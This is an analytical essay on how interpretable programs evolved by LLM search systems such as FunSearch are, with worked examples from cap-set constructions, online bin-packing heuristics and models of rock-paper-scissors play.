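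This caution is justified because the fit supports some of their conclusions better than others. The program for people predicted the language models' moves significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true, which is good evidence that people and these models play differently. The evidence about the size of each player's model of its opponent is weaker, because the programs evolved for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 were almost interchangeable. The reported differences were at most 0.017, even though one program stores 27 numbers about the opponent and the other two store nine.

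The program for people can also learn patterns through its payoff table, which records what worked after earlier moves. An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so the three frequencies in the opponent model are little help in predicting its next move. The program can still learn to beat this opponent with the payoff table. A more direct test would be to give this program a nine-number opponent model, change nothing else, and see whether it predicts people any better.

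The familiar ideas in the programs may also come partly from the language model that wrote them. The prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in behavioural game theory, psychology and reinforcement learning, and payoff tables are standard in reinforcement learning. Nearly all the programs on the Pareto frontiers for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro had such a table, and most of those that fitted well modelled the opponent. The researchers take this as a sign that these ideas are important for explaining the data. But a single language model could also keep producing the same textbook ideas when other explanations would fit equally well.

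### Whether the measures match human understanding

Wang and colleagues write that optimising Halstead effort made the programs more interpretable, but they report no experiment in which people tried to understand them. Their instructions to the language model also conflicted with the measure. They told the model to use descriptive names, explanatory comments and a separate line for each step, but names and comments do not lower Halstead effort, and separate lines can raise it, as the table above shows. Before publishing the code, they removed the comments by hand because they thought it read better without them, whereas the FunSearch team had added comments to theirs.

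The chosen programs aren't especially short. The one for people has more than 50 lines, and the one for GPT 5.1 has about 130. The GPT 5.1 program defines a function it never uses and includes the same payoff table twice. Deleting the unused function would lower the Halstead effort without changing any predictions, so "simplest" here means only the simplest program the search found.

Reading the code is still useful because it reveals problems that the fit doesn't show. The program for people counts a payoff as a win only if it is exactly 0.3 and as a loss only if it is exactly −0.1, which are the real payoffs divided by ten. It treats any other number as a tie. If an experimenter multiplied all the payoffs by ten, the program would treat every round as a tie, while people would still know when they had won. Wang and colleagues did test this change, but on the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash,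 which handles payoffs differently. Its likelihood fell only from 0.491 to 0.462.

Variable names can also mislead a reader. The program for people has a "stickiness" bonus, which the paper describes as a tendency to repeat one's last move. But in the printed code, the bonus appears to go to the move before last, because the variable for the "last" choice still holds the value from the previous round. In the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding bonus does go to the latest move. The fitted bonus in the program for people can also be negative, which would describe a tendency to avoid a move. Renaming the variable would not change the program's Halstead effort.

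Researchers could test Halstead effort with the approach of Kim and colleagues, who judged interpretability by how well people predict a method's results. Readers would study two programs that fit the same player equally well but differ in Halstead effort, then predict what each program would do next. If the measure works, they should predict faster and more accurately with the lower-effort program.

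## The cap set programs and the symmetry found by reading them

The best evidence that people can learn from evolved code comes from FunSearch's original work on cap sets. Its developers read two of the programs closely. They rebuilt a record-breaking set by hand from one, and noticed a symmetry in the other that led them to larger results.

### Four points on a grid

In two dimensions, the possible vectors are the nine points of a three-by-three grid. Three different points form a line if, in each position, their digits are all the same or all different. The rows, columns and diagonals are lines, and so are triples that wrap around the edge of the grid, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0). There are twelve lines, and a cap set is any set of points that contains none of them.

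The greedy skeleton builds a cap set here in four steps. Suppose every vector has the same priority, as with the starting function, and the skeleton takes tied vectors in counting order.

| Step | Vector added | Vectors newly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | none |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,2) |
| 3 | (1,0) | (2,0) and (2,2) |
| 4 | (1,1) | (1,2) and (2,1) |

Every point is now either in the set or ruled out, and the set consists of the four points whose digits are each 0 or 1.

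No cap set in the grid can have five points. Each row can hold at most two of them, so the rows would have to hold two, two and one. Besides its row, three lines pass through the point that is alone, and the other four points would all lie on those three lines. One of the lines would therefore contain two of the four, and the lone point would complete it. This argument explains why four is the maximum without using a program.

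### The set of 512 points in eight dimensions

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 vectors, and mathematicians had built it from cap sets in lower dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch no method for combining smaller sets, and it found a set of 512. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. In three to seven dimensions, FunSearch matched the best known sizes.

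The evolved priority function has about thirty lines. It gives each vector a starting score of 8 and counts its zeros. If there are none, it adds 64, then compares three pairs of digits and multiplies the score by 1.5 for each pair that matches. The code writes these comparisons as `el[1] == el[-1]`, `el[2] == el[-2]` and `el[3] == el[-3]`. Python numbers positions from 0 and counts negative positions back from the end, so the pairs are positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5.

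If the vector contains zeros, the function halves the score for each match in the first two pairs. For every vector, the function then loops through the digits. It adds 1 for each nonzero digit, and at each zero it multiplies the score by a factor that depends on how many zeros came before. Finally, it multiplies the score by 1.5 again for each match in the first two pairs.

A programmer can follow every line of this code, but it is much harder to see how the loop affects the ranking, or why the function should halve a score for a match and later raise it for the same match.

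Romera-Paredes and colleagues got their first clue from the order in which the skeleton had added the 512 vectors, not from the code. They report noticing that the first 128 vectors contained no zeros. The next 256 had four nonzero digits, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no natural order, so this pattern was visible only because a priority function had sorted the vectors.

The set contains exactly half of the 256 vectors without zeros. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code and saw how much depended on the three comparisons. They called a match between positions *i* and −*i* a reflection, and found that a vector without zeros is in the set exactly when it has at least two reflections.

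A short calculation shows how the code produces this result. For a vector without zeros, the whole function reduces to

$$\text{priority} = (72 \times 1.5^{\,r} + 8) \times 1.5^{\,s}$$

where $r$ is the number of reflections and $s$ is the number among the first two pairs only.

| Pairs that match | Vectors | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 32 | 564.75 |
| The first two | 32 | 382.5 |
| The third and one other | 64 | 255 |
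| One of the first two | 64 | 174 |
| Only the third | 32 | 116 |
| None | 32 | 80 |

No vector with a zero scores above 192, so the 128 vectors with at least two reflections come first. The skeleton accepts them all because vectors without zeros never break the rule among themselves, as the three-line example in the first section showed.

The 16 vectors with nonzero digits in positions 0 to 3 and zeros elsewhere come next, all scoring exactly 192. They determine what happens to the other half. For any vector $u$ without zeros, let $v$ be $u$ with its 1s and 2s swapped in positions 4 to 7, and let $x$ match $u$ in positions 0 to 3 and be zero elsewhere. Then $u$, $v$ and $x$ form a line, because their digits are all the same in each of the first four positions and all different in each of the last four.

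Each reflection compares one position in the first half with one in the second, so the swap turns every match into a mismatch and vice versa. If $u$ has two or three reflections, $v$ has one or none. The 16 new vectors therefore don't conflict with the 128 already in the set, but adding them excludes every remaining vector without zeros. This explains why the set contains exactly half of these vectors and why the cutoff is two reflections.

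Reflections also helped the researchers describe the other 384 vectors, but they had to study those vectors further to find the remaining conditions. When checking for reflections, two zeros count as a match. The resulting program builds the set directly from four groups of 128 vectors, without a priority function or greedy procedure.

| Nonzero digits | Where they can be | Condition on the digits |
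|---|---|---|
| 8 | Everywhere | At least two reflections |
| 4 | 8 listed choices of positions | None |
| 4 | 16 listed choices | Exactly one reflection |
| 5 | 8 listed choices | At most one reflection, and no equal nonzero digits in positions 1 and 7 or in 2 and 6 |

This program is easier to predict than the evolved one because a reader can check whether a given vector belongs to the set without running the greedy procedure. But the choices of positions are plain lists, beginning with (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 2, 5), and the researchers don't explain where they come from.

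The lists follow rules that are easier to see once the positions are sorted into the three reflected pairs and the two positions without a partner, 0 and 4. Each entry in the first list has either 0 or 4, and one position from every pair. Each entry in the second has either 0 or 4, both positions of the pair 1 and 7 or the pair 2 and 6, and one position from another pair. In the five-digit group, positions 3 and 5 are always nonzero. The other three nonzero positions are either three of 1, 2, 6 and 7, or one of those four plus 0 and 4.

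The rule for the first list fits the argument about swapping digits, which works for any choice of one position from each pair. However, sixteen choices satisfy that rule, and the set uses only eight of them. The rules also don't explain why the four groups contain no line when combined, or why they add up to so many points. People can now describe the 512-point set completely, but they only partly understand why it works.

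The researchers also noticed a resemblance to the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, with 112 points. Their program for it, based on published descriptions, takes the 32 vectors without zeros that have one or three reflections and adds every vector whose three nonzero digits occupy one of ten listed sets of positions. Both constructions use half the vectors without zeros and a selection of vectors in which half the digits are nonzero. The eight-dimensional set also needs the group with five nonzero digits, which has no counterpart in the Hill cap.

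The similarity may be partly because the same people wrote both programs and described both sets in terms of reflections. They suggest studying whether such constructions extend to higher dimensions. Someone who knew the answer could probably also explain much more fully why the 512-point set is so large.

### How admissible sets give bounds in every dimension

For many mathematicians, the record in any one dimension matters less than how fast the largest cap set grows. If $c_n$ is its size in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is

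$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$$

so that $c_n$ is roughly $C^n$ when $n$ is large. Any single cap set gives a lower bound, because joining each vector of one cap set to each vector of another produces a cap set in the combined dimension. The four points on the grid give $C \ge 4^{1/2} = 2$. The 512-point set gives $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, which was already below the best known bound of 2.2180.

The better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets. An admissible set $A(n,w)$ consists of vectors of $n$ digits, exactly $w$ of them nonzero. No two vectors may have their nonzero digits in the same set of positions. Any three different vectors must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in any order. If the set has a vector for every possible choice of $w$ positions, it is full-size and we write it $I(n,w)$. For example,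 the vectors 022, 102 and 110 form an $I(3,2)$, because their middle digits are 2, 0 and 1.

Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, use a simple version of the recipe that shows what these conditions are for. It starts with three small cap sets, $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$. $A_0$ contains only the zero vector, $A_1$ and $A_2$ do not contain it, and no member of $A_1$ adds up to zero with a member of $A_2$. The recipe then replaces each digit of an admissible vector with the small set of the same number. For example, the vector 102 becomes all the points made of a member of $A_1$, then the zero vector, then a member of $A_2$. The large cap set consists of all the points produced this way from the admissible vectors.

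If three points come from three different admissible vectors, then in some position the vectors' digits are 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, or 0, 1 and 2. In the first two cases, the blocks in that position add up to a single member of $A_1$ or $A_2$, which is not zero. In the third, they add up to a member of $A_1$ plus a member of $A_2$, which is not zero either, so the three points cannot form a line. If two of the points come from the same admissible vector, that vector has a 0 in some position where the other does not, and the same reasoning applies. Three points from one vector cannot form a line because the small sets are cap sets.

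A larger admissible set gives more points and therefore a better bound, and a computer can search for one because admissible sets are finite. Tyrrell (2022), in *New lower bounds for cap sets*, obtained the bound of 2.2180 from an $I(11,7)$ found by computer.

### The symmetry in the twelve-digit program

FunSearch found a full-size $I(12,7)$, which has 792 vectors and raises the bound to 2.2184. Its priority function loops over the twelve positions and adjusts the score according to the digits there. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried to understand this function and noticed two things about how it uses the position `i`.

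First, the function compares `el[i]` only with `el[i - 4]` and `el[i - 8]`. Negative positions wrap around, so the three digits always come from one of four groups of positions: (0, 4, 8), (1, 5, 9), (2, 6, 10) or (3, 7, 11). Second, the function otherwise uses `i` only as `i % 4`, its remainder after division by four, which is the same for all three positions in a group.

If the digits of one group are rotated, so that the digit in position 0 moves to 4, the one in 4 to 8, and the one in 8 to 0, the loop adds the same terms in a different order. The function therefore gives a vector and all its rotated versions the same priority.

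The researchers had started to notice these features in the original function, and the longer version described earlier made them easier to see. The original contains both `i % 4` and `el[i - 4]`, so a patient reader could have found the symmetry there too.

A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set. The skeleton could accept one vector and then reject its rotated version because it conflicts with vectors added in between. The researchers checked the 792 vectors and found that rotating any of the four groups leaves the set unchanged.

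They then guessed that large symmetric sets might exist for other numbers of digits, and wrote a new skeleton that searches only for those. The new skeleton divides each vector into groups of three digits and treats the rotations of a group as one pattern. Only seven patterns are possible, because the rotations of the others would conflict with each other:

000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111, 222

For 24 digits, this leaves $7^8$, or about 5.8 million, candidates instead of $3^{24}$, or about 282 billion. The old skeleton stores a score for every vector. For 24 digits, that would have needed more than a terabyte of memory, and the limit was 5 gigabytes. The researchers also proved that a collection of patterns always expands into a valid admissible set if it obeys a somewhat stricter version of the rules. The proof does not depend on the evolved code.

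FunSearch quickly found symmetric sets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 digits for every possible number of nonzero digits. The new skeleton then led to a full-size $I(15,10)$, which gives a bound of 2.2194, and to the $A(24,17)$ described earlier, which gives 2.2202. The second set has 237,984 of the 346,104 vectors that a full-size set would have.

### How much the reading contributed

FunSearch had improved the bound by 0.0004 before anyone used the symmetry. With the symmetry, it added another 0.0018, about four fifths of the total improvement. FunSearch had also failed to find an $I(15,10)$ without the symmetry, so the larger results seem to depend on what the researchers noticed.

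The researchers got a hypothesis from the code. They themselves checked it on the set they had, proved that it could be used more generally, and built it into the next search. In the terms of the first section, they had part of an explanation, because they could now use the idea without the program. They still didn't know why admissible sets can have this symmetry and be so large. They also print the priority functions for $I(15,10)$ and $A(24,17)$, but don't report learning anything new from them.

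Romera-Paredes and colleagues present this exchange as an example of how mathematicians and language models can work together, and say the process can be repeated. They call the chance to inspect the code and learn something new from it "a unique feature of searching in function space".

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), reviewing the FunSearch paper in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, calls the exchange the most interesting part of the project and agrees that it depended on human-readable code. But he gives "99.99% of the credit" to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team, who by Davis's account noticed the symmetry. Ellenberg is a leading expert on cap sets and helped prove the best upper bound on the capacity, so few other readers would have been as well prepared to notice it.

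Davis also points out that nobody told the language model what problem it was working on, so it could not have introduced the symmetry as an idea about admissible sets. He thinks it is impossible to predict whether such an exchange will happen again, because the history of AI in mathematics includes several exciting results that led to nothing similar. He notes that the paper doesn't list the other problems, if any, on which the team tried FunSearch. Without that list, one success is little evidence of how often reading the code is useful. He rejects the argument from Kolmogorov complexity because of brute-force programs like the one discussed earlier.

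Davis is right that a person had to recognise the symmetry and see how to use it, but 99.99% seems too high. The handmade constraints that had helped the SAT solver came from Tyrrell, who studied smaller admissible sets and used what he called "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". FunSearch found a larger admissible set than the solver could, and it was one of the rare symmetric ones. Ellenberg and his colleagues could not have noticed its symmetry until FunSearch found it.

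The symmetry is a property of the 792 vectors, so standard software for finding symmetries could in principle have detected it from the list alone, without a search among programs. For the 512-point set, the first clue came from the list. But in both cases the researchers learned from the code which positions to compare, and they might not have thought to look for these patterns without it.

### Later records and a new use for the 512 points

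*X-evolve* (2025), another group's program search with language models, also searched for symmetric admissible sets. It matched FunSearch's $I(15,10)$ and $A(24,17)$, and found an $A(27,19)$ with 1,270,863 vectors. This raised the bound slightly, to 2.2203.

Hametner and Tyrrell proved in June 2026 that no single cap set gives the best possible bound through repeated products, because a better one always exists in some higher dimension. The improvement can be tiny. Their construction changes the record of 2.2203 at the 452nd decimal place.

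Larger gains came later in the year. Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175, and in November Lu (2026) proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* that the capacity is greater than 2.2292.

| Lower bound | Year | Main ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2180 | 2022 | $I(11,7)$ |
| 2.2184 | 2023 | $I(12,7)$ from FunSearch |
| 2.2194 | 2023 | Symmetric $I(15,10)$ from FunSearch |
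| 2.2202 | 2023 | Symmetric $A(24,17)$ from FunSearch |
| 2.2203 | 2025 | $A(27,19)$ from X-evolve |
| 2.22175 | 2026 | Naslund's construction |
| 2.2292 | 2026 | Lu's construction |

The best upper bound is about 2.7551. FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the 2022 gap between the lower and upper bounds. Lu's bound improved on FunSearch's by four times as much as FunSearch's had improved on Tyrrell's.

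Lu's proof uses the 512 points but not FunSearch's admissible sets. The construction labels each position in a long word as marked or ordinary, and allows different vectors in each kind. Two marked vectors and one ordinary vector must never add up to zero. In one dimension, this works if the only marked digit is 0 and the ordinary digits are 1 and 2. Lu needed a seven-dimensional version with many more vectors to choose from.

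Lu got one by deleting the digit in position 0 from each of FunSearch's 512 vectors. This leaves 160 seven-digit vectors that each occur twice, once from a vector that began with 1 and once from a vector that began with 2. Another 192 occur once, from vectors that began with 0. The marked vectors are the 160 plus 22 more. The ordinary vectors are the 200 seven-digit vectors that never add up to zero with any two of the 160.

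The pairs are already visible in the program that Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote by hand. Its conditions depend on whether the digit in position 0 is zero, but never on whether it is 1 or 2, so changing a 1 there to a 2 always gives another vector in the set. Lu's paper doesn't explain the set's size, but it uses the 512 points as a building block in bounding the capacity, a role they did not have when FunSearch found them.

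## The bin-packing heuristics and what it took to understand them

In FunSearch's other main problem, online bin packing, the evolved program is itself the result. Two scheduling researchers went through FunSearch's best packing rules line by line. They could understand one rule by reading it, but needed a series of experiments to understand the other.

### Online bin packing and FunSearch's results

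The aim is to pack items that arrive one at a time into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible. Two simple rules are standard. *First fit* checks the bins from oldest to newest and puts the item in the first one with room. *Best fit* puts the item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Both open a new bin only when no open bin has room.

FunSearch's skeleton passes the evolved function the item's size and the space left in each bin that can hold the item, including empty bins. The function scores each bin, and the skeleton puts the item into the bin with the highest score, or the first such bin if several tie. The search started from best fit.

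Romera-Paredes and colleagues used two kinds of simulated data. In the OR-Library benchmarks, a public collection of test problems, bins have a capacity of 150 and all item sizes from 20 to 100 are equally likely. In the other data, bins have a capacity of 100 and item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, here a rough bell shape centred near 40. They evolved one rule for the uniform data, using 20 sequences of 120 items, and another for the Weibull data, using five sequences of 5,000 items. The table gives the excess bins used, as a percentage of a lower bound on the number any packing would need, even one planned with all the items known in advance.

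| Data | Items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Uniform | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The last row comes from a single sequence, which needs roughly 40,000 bins. Best fit exceeded the lower bound by about 1,500 bins, and the evolved rule exceeded it by about a dozen.

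The improvement is easy to reproduce. All ten of FunSearch's repeated runs on Weibull data beat best fit. Saketos and colleagues also beat best fit on the OR-Library data, using their own version of the search and a DeepSeek model. *X-evolve* did about as well as FunSearch on the OR-Library data with only around 100 model calls.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that several of the evolved rules use the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise tend to choose a bin that will have more space left. According to the supplement to their paper, the reason is that no item in the uniform data is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled, and best fit often leaves such gaps.

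That is a real explanation, but it doesn't specify how tight the fit must be. The short function that the paper prints as an example doesn't state this either. It penalises the fullest bin by the fourth power of the gap and makes several other adjustments. If the only alternatives are empty bins, this arithmetic puts an item of size 70 in the fullest bin when the gap is at most 11, and in a new bin when it is 12 or more. For an item of size 100, the largest gap allowed is 9.

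The function also does something that the summary doesn't suggest. If one bin has 85 left and another has 88, it puts an item of 70 in the second, leaving 18, rather than in the first, which would leave 15, although both gaps are useless on this data.

### The ladder in c12

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (October 2025, revised June 2026), Herrmann and Pallez analysed the best evolved rule for each kind of data. They call the rule for uniform data c12 and the rule for Weibull data c14.

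c12 is a ladder of eleven if/else branches. Each branch checks the gap, meaning the space that would remain in the bin after the item went in, and returns a fixed score.

| Gap | Score | When c12 uses such a bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 | Whenever there is one |
| 3 | 3 | If there is nothing tighter |
| 4–5 | 2 | If there is nothing tighter |
| 6–7 | 1 | If there is nothing tighter |
| 8–9 | 0.9 | Never |
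| 10–12 | 0.95 | Never |
| 13–15 | 0.97 | Never |
| 16–18 | 0.98 | Never |
| 19–20 | 0.98 | Never |
| 21 | 0.98 | Never |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | If no bin has a gap of 7 or less |

Any programmer can follow the code, but the last column takes some thought. The largest item is 100, so an empty bin always leaves a gap of at least 50 and scores 0.99. A bin with a gap between 8 and 21 scores less, so c12 never chooses it. A reader who didn't know that the skeleton always supplies empty bins could easily mistake the rising scores from 0.9 to 0.98 for a meaningful preference.

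Herrmann and Pallez point out that deleting five of the branches, ten lines in all, would have no effect. The branch for gaps up to 21 has to stay, because without it those gaps would also score 0.99. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they removed unused lines from the functions they printed, but they left these ten in.

c12 reduces to a rule with two thresholds. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in any bin, c12 uses the tightest such bin. Otherwise, it uses the first bin where the item would leave a gap of at least 22, which may be an empty bin. The actual code is slightly coarser. For example, it treats gaps of 4 and 5 as equal. Herrmann and Pallez tested a version that always picks the tightest bin when the gap would be 7 or less. Over 1,000 sequences of 500 items, both versions used about 2.0% fewer bins than best fit.

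Suppose one bin has 85 units of space left and an item of size 70 arrives. Best fit puts the item there and leaves 15, which no later item can fill. c12 scores that bin 0.97 and an empty bin 0.99, so it opens a new bin.

Now c12 has two bins, with 85 and 80 left. If items of 80 and 85 come next, it fills both bins, while best fit needs a third. But if no more items come, c12 has used two bins where one was enough.

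The same kind of rule can be much harder to spot in shorter code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also print what they call a simple heuristic for the uniform data, with three lines of arithmetic, a logarithm and constants such as 1.56. For an item of size 70, it uses the tightest bin if that leaves a gap of 11 or less, and otherwise the first bin that would have at least 32 left. Both thresholds change with the size of the item, and neither appears in the code. The long ladder is easier to predict because its thresholds are written in the code.

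### The neighbouring bin in c14

c14 has only four lines, but Herrmann and Pallez found it much harder to understand. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with space $r$ left, where $c$ is the capacity of an empty bin, its first line computes

$$f(r) = \frac{(r-c)^2}{s} + \frac{r^2}{s^2} + \frac{r^2}{s^3}$$

This value is high for a nearly full bin and falls as the bin gets emptier, except for a slight rise when it is almost empty. The second line makes the score negative for every bin that the item wouldn't fill exactly. If the code stopped there, it would use a perfect fit when there was one and otherwise almost always open a new bin.

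The third line is `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`. It takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the bin before it in the list. If neither bin is a perfect fit, the result for bin $i$ is

$$f(r_{i-1}) - f(r_i)$$

so a bin scores well if it is fairly empty and the bin before it is fairly full. There is no obvious reason why a bin's neighbour should matter, since the list simply follows the order in which the rule opened the bins.

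In a small example, items of 45 and 30 have arrived, c14 has put them in separate bins, and the next item is 40.

| Order of the first two items | Space left in each bin | Scores | Where the 40 goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, then 30 | 55, 70, 100 | −52.6, 26.9, 19.2 | The bin with 70 left |
| 30, then 45 | 70, 55, 100 | −25.6, −26.9, 46.2 | A new bin |

The two cases differ only in the order of the bins in the list, but c14 makes a different decision in each.

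Herrmann and Pallez write that at this line they could no longer understand the rule from its code alone. They had seen that the formula favours emptier bins, so they compared c14 with *worst fit*, which puts each item into the open bin with the most space. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and checked where worst fit would have put each one.

When both rules used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would have used one that was already open. The researchers measured how much space the open bin would have had left in those cases, and found that c14 tends to open a new bin when that space would be less than about 20.

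They summarise c14 as a rule that places each item in a bin it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, the item goes in the emptiest open bin if that leaves a gap of more than 20, and in a new bin if not. They add that the differences between this summary and the real rule are not negligible. The example above includes one, since under the summary the item of 40 would go into the bin with 70 left in both cases, leaving a gap of 30.

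The threshold of 20 appears nowhere in the code, but it makes sense for the data. Herrmann and Pallez note in the slides for a July 2025 workshop talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, that only 8.4% of the Weibull items are smaller than 20. A gap smaller than that will therefore often stay empty.

They say that getting this far took scheduling expertise, several attempts and repeated experiments, and that their paper describes only the attempts that worked. They follow Kim and colleagues in calling a method interpretable if a user can correctly predict its results, and they conclude that c14 is not interpretable. In the terms of the first section, c14 is readable but not predictable.

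They also looked at a rule from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later system that evolves a description in words together with the code. Its rule for the same Weibull data is easier to analyse, because each bin's score depends only on that bin and the item. Unless the fit is almost exact, the main part of the score for an item of size $s$ and a gap of $g$ is

$$\frac{s\sqrt{g}}{s+g}$$

For an item of 40, the rule therefore accepts a gap of 0, 1, or at least 27, and otherwise opens a new bin. These thresholds again don't appear in the code, but a reader can derive them with a little algebra. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the underlying principle is the same as in c12 and c14.

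### A replacement with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned this principle into a general rule with two adjustable thresholds, $a$ and $b$:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most $a$ in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would keep more than $b$, and choose among them by first fit, worst fit or best fit.
3. If there is no such open bin, open a new one.

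They call the three versions ab-FirstFit, ab-WorstFit and ab-BestFit. With first fit and thresholds of 7 and 21, the rule is almost exactly c12.

On the uniform data with 500 items, ab-FirstFit did best with $a = 5$ and $b = 24$. It used 2.1% fewer bins than best fit, compared with 2.0% fewer for c12. On the Weibull data with 5,000 items, ab-WorstFit did best with $a = 1$ and $b$ around 21. It used 3.3% fewer bins than best fit, the same as c14 to one decimal place, while EoH's rule used 3.2% fewer.

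The researchers call their new rules more efficient than the evolved ones, but these margins are tiny. They also seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same sequences they used to test the rules, which would slightly favour their rules. Still, the comparison shows that two thresholds are enough to match the evolved rules. All their experiments, including the search for good thresholds, take a few minutes on a laptop.

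The simple rule is also easier to adapt. In the talk, Herrmann and Pallez suggested how to set the thresholds for uniform sizes between $x$ and $y$:

$$a = \frac{x}{3}, \qquad b = x + 1$$

For sizes from 20 to 100, this gives about 6.7 and 21, very close to the thresholds in c12. If the smallest item were 30 instead, the formula would give 10 and 31. For Weibull data, they suggested using the size that 8.4% of the items fall below. The code of c12 and c14 contains no guidance on how to make such changes.

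#### Why it works, and when it fails

According to Herrmann and Pallez, the rule saves bins only when there are many items and few of them are small. The rule avoids mediocre fits and keeps bins open for better ones, which uses extra bins at first and saves bins overall only if enough items arrive later. It also treats small gaps as useless, which is wrong if many small items could fill them.

Their tests support the first condition. With fewer than 90 items from the uniform distribution, c12 did worse on average than best fit. In FunSearch's own results, the advantage over best fit on the uniform data also grows with the number of items, from 0.5 percentage points with 120 items to 2.5 with 1,000. On the Weibull data, c14 did even worse than c12 when there were few items, and ab-WorstFit needed far fewer items than c14 to reach about the same performance.

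The new rules still have the same weakness. Herrmann and Pallez write that they can use as much as

$$\frac{c}{c-b}$$

times the optimal number of bins. Their example has only items smaller than $b$, so that the rule stops filling each bin while a space of about $b$ is left. With a capacity of 150 and $b = 24$, the ratio is about 1.19.

The loss can be larger than that. If every item had size 67, putting two in a bin would leave a gap of 16, so c12 and ab-FirstFit would both give each item its own bin and use twice as many bins as best fit, however many items arrived. Item sizes therefore also have to vary enough for better-fitting items to arrive, as they do in both kinds of test data. This failure is easy to find once the rule is written as two thresholds.

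### Tests on other data

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested how well such rules work outside the data that produced them. They ran five evolved rules, including c12, c14 and EoH's, and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problems from twelve datasets. Best fit had the lowest average excess, 5.85%, and c12 came second. The rule c14 came last on every dataset, even one with Weibull sizes but different parameters, and its average excess was 113.21%.

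Herrmann and Pallez's analysis suggests why c12 and c14 performed so differently. In nine of the twelve datasets, the bins have a capacity of at least 1,000, and in one the capacity is as high as 1.5 million. At that scale, gaps of 21 or less are rare, so c12 almost always uses the first bin with room, which is the first fit heuristic. c12's second place is therefore weak evidence that the evolved strategy itself works elsewhere.

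c14 relies on perfect fits, which are common when sizes and capacities are whole numbers up to 100 but rare when they run into the thousands. That may be much of the reason it does so badly. Herrmann and Pallez saw a similar collapse with a different Weibull distribution and bins of 500, where c14's result was too poor to fit on their chart.

Sim and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to create problems that one rule wins, all with item sizes between 20 and 100. On the problems that c12 did not win, it came within 2% of the winner 77% of the time, compared with 53% for best fit, while c14 never came that close. So c12 carries over to new problems with item sizes in the range it was evolved for, including problems designed to favour other rules.

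Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed only that their rules generalize to longer sequences of the same kind, so these results do not contradict them. But the results matter to anyone who might use the code, because c14 runs without an error on any item sizes, and nothing in its formula indicates that it may use more than twice as many bins as necessary.

#### Tuning the constants

Sim and colleagues then tried to improve the evolved rules by adjusting their constants with irace, a standard tuning program. They allowed each rule 5,000 evaluations on new problems of the kind it was evolved for. c12 got much worse. Its excess on the OR-Library problems with 1,000 items rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, above best fit's 4.94%.

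They conclude that the evolved rules are too specialised for tuning to help. For c12, the two-threshold analysis suggests another reason. Most of the ladder's roughly twenty constants either have no effect or matter only through their order. For example, if one score in the unused range rises above 0.99, c12 starts leaving the gaps it should avoid.

Herrmann and Pallez could try every combination of two thresholds on a grid because they knew which numbers mattered. But they chose new thresholds for each distribution and left c12 and c14 unchanged, so where their rules do better on new distributions, part of the advantage comes from tuning.

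### How strong the case against the claim is

The argument depends mostly on c14. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that c12 was relatively easy to interpret, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described its strategy and why it works. Herrmann and Pallez added the exact thresholds, the number of items needed and a way to adapt the rule. So people did get a useful explanation of c12 from readable code, although the one in the original paper was incomplete.

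Herrmann and Pallez have also expressed different degrees of doubt about how easily the evolved rules can be understood. In their July 2025 slides, they conclude that the rules are interpretable and generalizable, but add "not that easily ?" in brackets. In their paper, they call the rules "largely opaque even to domain experts". These are two experts' judgements of a handful of functions, and nobody has measured how long other readers would need to understand the rules or how well they would predict the rules' decisions.

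The simpler rule also came from studying the evolved ones. Herrmann and Pallez improved on those rules by understanding them, much as FunSearch's developers did with the cap set symmetry. Herrmann and Pallez say their study seems to support the kind of exchange between researchers and FunSearch that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed.

They argue, however, that they came to understand c14 by watching what it did, and that a complete black box would have required the same kind of analysis. This is too strong. By their own account, they compared c14 with worst fit because they saw from the formula that emptier bins score higher. As with the set of 512 points, the code helped them decide what to look for, and they could not have found that clue as readily in a neural network. But they didn't get the threshold of 20 from reading the formula.

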